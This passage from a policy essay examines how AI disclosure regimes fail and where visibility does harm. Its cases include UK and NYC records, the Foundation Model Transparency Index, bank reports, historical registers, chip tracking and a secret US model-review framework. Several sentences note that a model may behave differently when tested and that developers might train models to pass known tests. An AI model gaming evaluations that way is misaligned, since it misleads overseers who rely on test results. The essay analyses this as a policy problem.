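Departments were slow to publish even the compulsory records. LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* reports that only 33 were online in January 2025 and that a parliamentary committee warned the delay was endangering public trust. The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* says the committee thought too few departments were reporting and asked for an update within six months. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to file, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers had backed the requirement but that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Hess-Rheingans's team had to draw up a plan for working through the departments.

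This seems to have helped. The government promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record of every covered tool its departments had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target and that the total had reached 125 by about April 2026. By August, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

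However, the target left out the public bodies attached to each department and covered only tools that departments had identified. A department that overlooked a tool, or decided that it wasn't covered, could still meet the target. According to the records, departments now report the tools on their own lists, but outsiders have no independent count to check those lists against.

New York City has a similar gap in its records of its own agencies' AI use. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more fully, or just using more AI.

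### Reports that leave out what matters

Some organisations publish the required document but put little in it. Since February 2025, Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little of substance.

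A report can also be accurate and still hide the problem it is supposed to reveal. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that New York City's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 40 men and 20 women for one job, and 20 men and 40 women for the other. The impact ratio is 0.5 in each job, far below 0.8. In the merged data, the software selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.

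*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on AI developers. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The index has 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company has disclosed, and the company gets one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

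The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The five best-known American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

The averages exaggerate how much companies changed their behaviour. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which let them reveal things they had never published. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added several companies, including low-scoring xAI. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its main model with $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*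 reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but cautions that the criteria had changed.

Training compute, training data and the way people use the models are among the subjects AI companies disclose least, even though several laws use training compute to decide whom to regulate. Most companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. None adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. A model may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so even a truthful report of its results can mislead.

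The index mostly measures voluntary disclosure, because it predates California's law and the EU's enforcement powers. It also gives every question equal weight, so disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing the risks a company tested for. A company could raise its score by answering the questions that matter least.

### A million reports from banks

When an American bank notices a suspicious transaction or client, it must file a suspicious activity report with a unit of the Treasury. Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* says these reports usually contain basic facts about the client and the transaction, with a short account of what worried the bank. Gao et al. (2022) report that banks filed about 840,000 in 2014 and more than 1.1 million, or roughly 3,000 a day, in 2019.

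Takáts (2006) argues in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that banks may file more reports of money laundering because they fear fines, rather than because they have become more vigilant. Banks pay a fine if they fail to report money laundering, but not if they report an innocent customer. A large enough fine therefore leads them to report transactions they hardly suspect, which makes the reports less useful for choosing whom to investigate.

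A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let $q$ be the chance that a transaction is money laundering, $d$ the chance that the authorities later discover laundering that the bank didn't report, $F$ the fine and $c$ the cost of filing a report. A bank that cares only about money will file when

$$q > \frac{c}{d\,F}.$$

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100 and the authorities discover half of all unreported laundering. If the fine for failing to report is $10,000, the bank files when it sees at least a 2 percent chance of laundering. Raising the fine to $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.02 percent.

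Suppose the bank has 1,000 transactions with a 10 percent chance of being money laundering and 100,000 with a 0.1 percent chance. Under the smaller fine, it reports only the 1,000, of which about 100 are laundering. Under the larger fine, it reports all 101,000, of which about 200 are laundering. If investigators have time for only 1,000 reports and can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones, they will find about two cases under the larger fine instead of about 100, even though the bank has reported twice as many.

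The result depends on investigators being unable to sort the reports. If banks honestly marked the most suspicious ones, investigators could start there and lose little. The evidence from real investigations is mixed. *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations* (Hardy) summarises a critical study by RUSI, a British think tank. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential Italian data to compare banks before and after inspections. They found that inspections increased reporting and that the additional reports were not all low-quality. The increase was most notable when the authority followed up with action.

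These findings are compatible because an inspector can examine how a bank chooses what to report, while a fine for failing to report only gives the bank a reason to file. The difference matters for any rule that requires AI developers to report near misses. If the penalty for omitting one is severe and the definition is loose, developers could protect themselves by reporting every software error.

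### Which remedy for which failure?

The table gives a rough judgement of how well five remedies would deal with each failure.

| Remedy | Firms decide they are exempt | Organisations don't file | Reports leave things out | Too many reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory "not covered" filing | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | No effect | Slightly worse |
| Reports from third parties | Shows who has a tool, but not how they use it | Helps a lot | Helps a little | Worse |
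| Random audits | Shows how many exemptions are false | Helps | Helps, if auditors can see the underlying data | Helps a little |
| Trained staff | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps |
| Fewer but better questions | No effect | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |

New York City's hiring law would benefit most from a "not covered" filing. Every employer above a certain size would declare each year that it uses no hiring software, that it uses some but is exempt for a stated reason, or that the law covers it. Failing to file would itself be a violation, which officials could detect by comparing the forms with payroll records. New York's state legislature approved a broader version in June. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes the bill, under which businesses with more than 50 employees may have to file annual reports on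 how AI affects their hiring and business practices. Most of these reports might be dull, but computers can easily sort short forms with fixed answers.

Employers could still claim false exemptions, but officials could estimate how common that is through random audits. Suppose 250 employers file as exempt and officials inspect 30 of them at random. If 6 turn out to be covered, the best estimate is that 20 percent of the exemptions are false, with a likely range of about 8 to 39 percent. That is imprecise, but much better than not knowing whether compliance is 10 percent or 100. The city has already done 32 reviews, so 30 inspections would be slightly fewer, although each would take longer because inspectors would have to see how recruiters use the software.

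Third parties could supply some of the missing information, as employers and banks do for Danish tax officials. Most employers lease their hiring software, so the sellers have lists of customers. The city has no authority over sellers based elsewhere, but a state or national government could require the lists from more of them. A seller still wouldn't know how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any program that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. A customer list would then be nearly enough to show who is covered, but the law would also apply to some employers who barely look at the scores.

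For government departments, the best third party is probably whoever controls the money. The British parliamentary committee wanted stronger spending controls for high-risk AI. A finance ministry could go further and withhold money for a new tool until the department publishes its record. This check would not cover tools that staff get for free.

One review found one problem and another found at least 17 in the same documents, which suggests that trained staff matter most once the reports have arrived. DLA Piper reports that the New York City agency has agreed to train its staff, adopt written procedures and ask some employers to demonstrate their software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) adds that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. *Null Compliance* had noted that the hiring law gives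 the agency no power to investigate proactively. The city could test the improvement cheaply by giving the new staff the same 32 audits and counting the problems they find.

An even easier fix is to ask better questions. Officials could start from a decision they have to make and ask only for information that would change it. Someone deciding whether to delay a model's release needs to know who tested it, for what, under which conditions and with what result. A ten-page statement of the company's principles wouldn't help. But a company may neglect whatever the form leaves out, so officials would have to change some of the questions from time to time.

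Governments could use stronger tools than disclosure, but these have similar weaknesses. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. A Stanford HAI policy brief based on the paper, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which could take years to set up. It also warns that licensing could burden small developers so heavily that a few rich companies dominate the market. Many of the same concerns, according to the brief, apply to disclosure, registration and auditing.

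A legislature may require audits without deciding how they should be done. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York City's rules largely left auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same program. Licensing would require even more of officials, who would have to decide before release whether a model was safe enough to sell, and an agency that found one problem in 32 short audit reports would not have been ready to do that.

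## When does making AI visible do harm?

Most remedies for weak disclosure give officials more information. This can do harm even when the information is accurate and the officials are honest, because someone else may later obtain the information, and because people change their behavior when they expect to have to report it.

### A register that changed hands

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, described a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify town administration and help social research. By early 1941, under German occupation, the official J. L. Lentz had adapted it to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reports that these registers and the related identity cards played an important role in catching people for deportation. Of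 the Jews living in the Netherlands, 73 percent died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

The three countries differed in other ways, so the register can't explain the whole gap. The Netherlands had a Nazi civilian government, Belgium had a military one, and German troops didn't occupy southern France until late 1942. Stronger evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees had avoided registering. People who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide. But a senior German official in the occupation government and the British historian Bob Moore both stressed how much the register mattered.

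Records that name no one can still help persecutors. Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau released the first of a series of tables on people of Japanese ancestry. It later gave the army maps showing how many of them lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with the internment. Figures on AI use could be just as revealing. Suppose an AI company's monthly totals show that three of the 40 people at a warehouse asked a chatbot how to start a union. An employer who saw the totals would have reason to start looking for those three, even without their names.

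Records of how people use AI, such as the text of their requests or a register that links each AI agent to its user, can be used against them. New York's list of frontier developers holds little that anyone could use against ordinary people. Records of use can also hurt people when they are wrong. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, mentions a man in Phoenix who sued the city after faulty Google data led to his wrongful arrest.

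Seltzer and Anderson describe five kinds of safeguard. The table's last column, which is not theirs, applies each safeguard to records of AI use.

| Safeguard | Example | Weakness | For records of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the sensitive item | The Dutch dropped religion from their register after the war | Nobody knows in advance what persecutors will look for | Record how much people use a model, not what they ask |
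| Sample or blur the data | A sample survey can't supply a full list of a group's members | The data become less useful | Survey a few thousand users |
| Split the data up | One survey kept the file linking names to answers in a foreign country | Protection is rarely complete | Companies keep the names and officials get totals |
| Forbid misuse by law | Census confidentiality laws | The US set its law aside in both world wars | Limit by law who may see the records |
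| Professional codes | The UN's principles for official statistics | Officials may be eager to help | Train and protect staff who refuse |

Professional codes have a serious weakness. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson examined, bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal seemed to matter more than ideology or fear. Lentz was a highly regarded specialist in population registers. The director of the US Census Bureau was willing to ignore the rules and help the authorities check on individual Japanese Americans even before Congress took up the law that suspended census confidentiality in 1942.

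Leaving the item out of the records protects people best, because a later government can't misuse what nobody recorded. But in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups want official statistics to identify those groups, since programmes to redress discrimination need the numbers. Population records have also provided important evidence for prosecuting human rights abuses. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack likewise depended on logs. Those logs recorded what a company's own agents did, so a law could require them without requiring anyone to store what customers ask.

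### A target for thieves

A register can be misused without a change of government, because hackers can steal its contents. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission later charged several people with using stolen company results to trade before the results were published.

The damage from such a theft would depend on what an AI register held. In Hadfield's proposal the developer keeps the weights, so a thief couldn't run the model but would get its technical details and the developer's notes on its risks. Competitors would probably value the technical details most. The notes on risks would interest criminals, who could use them to find weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed.

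Keeping everyone's details in one place adds to the risk. Suppose that each of 20 developers has a 5 percent chance per year of losing these details to hackers, so that on average one developer a year does. If all 20 also file them in a government register with the same 5 percent chance, the average nearly doubles, to 1.95. About once in twenty years, all 20 lose their details at once. If the register's chance were only 0.5 percent, the average would rise to just 1.1. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the thefts are independent.)

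The obvious remedy is to store less information. Hadfield wants a minimal set of disclosures, but also wants the register to give government experts an overview of the technology and help them build expertise, which is a reason to ask for more. Officials could learn more while storing less by reading the most sensitive details at the company's offices and recording only that they had read them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also worked at the company's offices.

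### Suspicion of tracked chips

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked those sales anyway in April 2025, then let them resume in July. In between, two members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which proposed location checks for chips. On 31 July, about two weeks after the block ended, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said US experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

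In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also recalled the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that gave the US government a way to read what users encrypted. Security researchers found serious flaws in the device, and Nvidia argued that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence.

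The denial didn't end the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, particularly for government or national security work. If suspicion drives buyers to another country's chips, the United States won't be able to track them at all, which defeats the purpose of tracking.

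It is unclear how much of this was about tracking. China also wants its own chipmakers to grow, and the US proposals gave it a convenient reason to turn buyers away from Nvidia. In January 2026, it cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy another Nvidia chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress at the time, so fear of tracking evidently didn't outweigh China's need for chips. Still, the dispute shows that a proposal can cause suspicion before any law requires tracking, even when the manufacturer says its chips have none.

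Supporters of location checks can answer that locating a chip doesn't require the power to turn it off. Openness about the method should also help. In its 2025 statement, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that customers control and agree to, but rejected controls built permanently into the chip. The tracking it made compulsory for some overseas cloud companies in November 2026 falls between the two, because Nvidia announced it openly but those customers can't refuse it. Private assurances help less, because buyers who hear of them may wonder what else the company hasn't written down. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff never put in writing their view that tracking was feasible.

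CSET recommends that a third party, certified by the US export-control agency, run the servers that check chips' locations. This would avoid the conflict of interest in letting chip companies check their own customers. But the arrangement might do less to reassure a foreign buyer whose main worry is the US government. The off-switch in Hadfield's proposed register raises a similar problem. A hospital in Lyon might hesitate to rely on a model that officials in Washington can stop, especially after the suspension of Fable 5.

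### The price of candour

A company that must report the faults it finds can avoid reporting by not looking for them. Let $q$ be the chance that an optional test finds a fault, $B$ what the company gains by fixing the fault early, $R$ what reporting the fault costs it, and $c$ the cost of the test. A company that cares only about money will run the test when

$$q\,(B-R) > c.$$

Suppose the test costs $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault worth $5 million to fix early. If reporting the fault costs $1 million, the expected gain before paying for the test is $400,000, so the company will run it. If reporting costs $6 million in delays and bad publicity, the company is better off not knowing, even if the test is free.

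Kolt and colleagues warned of this danger, but they based the warning on incentives, not on documented cases at AI companies. The formula also leaves out some of a developer's reasons to test, such as its staff's conscience. But some employers in New York City paid for bias audits and then didn't publish them, which suggests that companies do respond to the harm bad news can do them.

A safe harbour works by reducing $R$. If legal protection for early reports cut the cost from $6 million to $1 million, the test would be worthwhile again. Waiving a fine doesn't stop customers from leaving, so the protection will work better if the report stays confidential, at least until the developer has fixed the fault. The protection shouldn't cover harm that the developer causes after reporting, or a developer could report a fault, leave it in place and still be protected.

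Officials can also make it harder for developers to avoid testing for dangers. Hadfield's register would require developers to list the tests they have run, with penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries. If a developer had never tested whether its model would help with biological weapons, officials could see that from the register. The developer could still choose a test that is easy to pass, so officials would need to know what the test involved.

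Individuals face a similar choice about whether to admit using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Participants consistently put less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Investors' trust in a company fell by 18 percent when they learned it had used AI to make an advertisement, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent, even though the work was the same.

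Schilke and Reimann found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as an admission, someone who cared only about being trusted would do better on average to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below half. This may help explain why so many workers don't mention their use of AI.

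Lower trust is not necessarily a harm. A client who can't judge a design's quality may reasonably want to know how the designer made it, and a label that changes the client's mind has given them relevant information. The University of Arizona also leaves open the possibility that the loss of trust might shrink if AI becomes more common and more reliable. The experiments tested how people judge someone who admits to them that they used AI, so they are better evidence about public labels than about confidential reports to a regulator. A regulator's staff may learn to treat a company that reports faults as more careful than one that reports none.

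### Plantations and smallholdings

Scott argued that states prefer plantations to smallholdings, regardless of which is better at farming. A plantation has one owner, one main crop and one set of accounts, so officials can tax it more easily than hundreds of families who each grow several crops. AI rules could likewise favour large developers, because officials can call a few chief executives to a meeting but can't call in everyone who publishes a modified model.

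Rinehart finds that technology companies, despite their enormous amounts of data, have the same narrowed vision that Scott saw in states. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 27 percent of Facebook users said the advertising categories the company had put them in didn't describe them accurately, and another 11 percent had no categories. Officials who know a handful of AI companies very well could similarly write rules that fit only those companies.

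Critics of AI regulation say the worst outcome is *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. A large developer might welcome expensive requirements because they would hurt its smaller rivals more. If complying costs $2 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million spends 0.4 percent of it, while one with $10 million spends 20 percent.

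California and New York largely avoid this problem, because their revenue threshold would exempt the smaller company from most of the duties. Hadfield also intends registration to be light for both large and small developers. The concern about regulatory capture applies more strongly to licensing, because a company that can't afford the licensing process can't sell its model at all.

Exempting small companies from paperwork doesn't give them any influence, though. If officials learn about AI mainly from the largest developers, they may come to share those companies' view of which risks matter and which remedies are practical. Exemption could also hurt a small company if customers have to check a register. A hospital that doesn't find the company's model there may buy from a larger competitor, even though the law didn't require the small company to register. This could be prevented if exempt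 developers could file a one-line entry stating that they are exempt.

Visibility can also disadvantage large developers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the new US framework for reviewing models covers some whose developers don't release their code. A company that keeps its model on its own machines may have to wait for the government's approval, while one that publishes its weights doesn't. Similarly, the state that favoured plantation owners could also tax them.

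### Rules that only the government can see

Under that framework, the government learns much more about AI companies than the public learns about the government. The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August 2026. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested it six days later under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The administration still hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The government soon sent the group 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

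In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government then refused to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

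- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of the trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed protection for legal advice and internal deliberations. Some of these reasons are sound. A developer that knew exactly which dangerous abilities officials test for might train its model to pass those tests, and spies could use a list of partners with early access to a powerful model to choose their targets.

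These reasons support hiding test questions and customers' names, but they hardly justify hiding everything. The tax code is public even though tax returns are confidential, so people can check whether officials apply it fairly. The government could similarly publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal, without publishing test results.

Without such rules, outsiders can't tell caution from favouritism. Allen argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their models and which customers get access to them. Protect Democracy is suing the government, so its account is one-sided, but the government's own list confirms that officials clear partners for early access. A customer that isn't cleared may fall months behind a competitor that is. Since the partners come from AI companies' customer lists, the arrangement probably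 favours organisations that already buy from the largest developers.

A judge or a congressional committee could examine the documents in private, which would provide a check without revealing the tests. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The government's legal authority for the reviews is also secret. When Protect Democracy asked for records identifying that authority, the government pointed to the draft executive order, which it also withheld.
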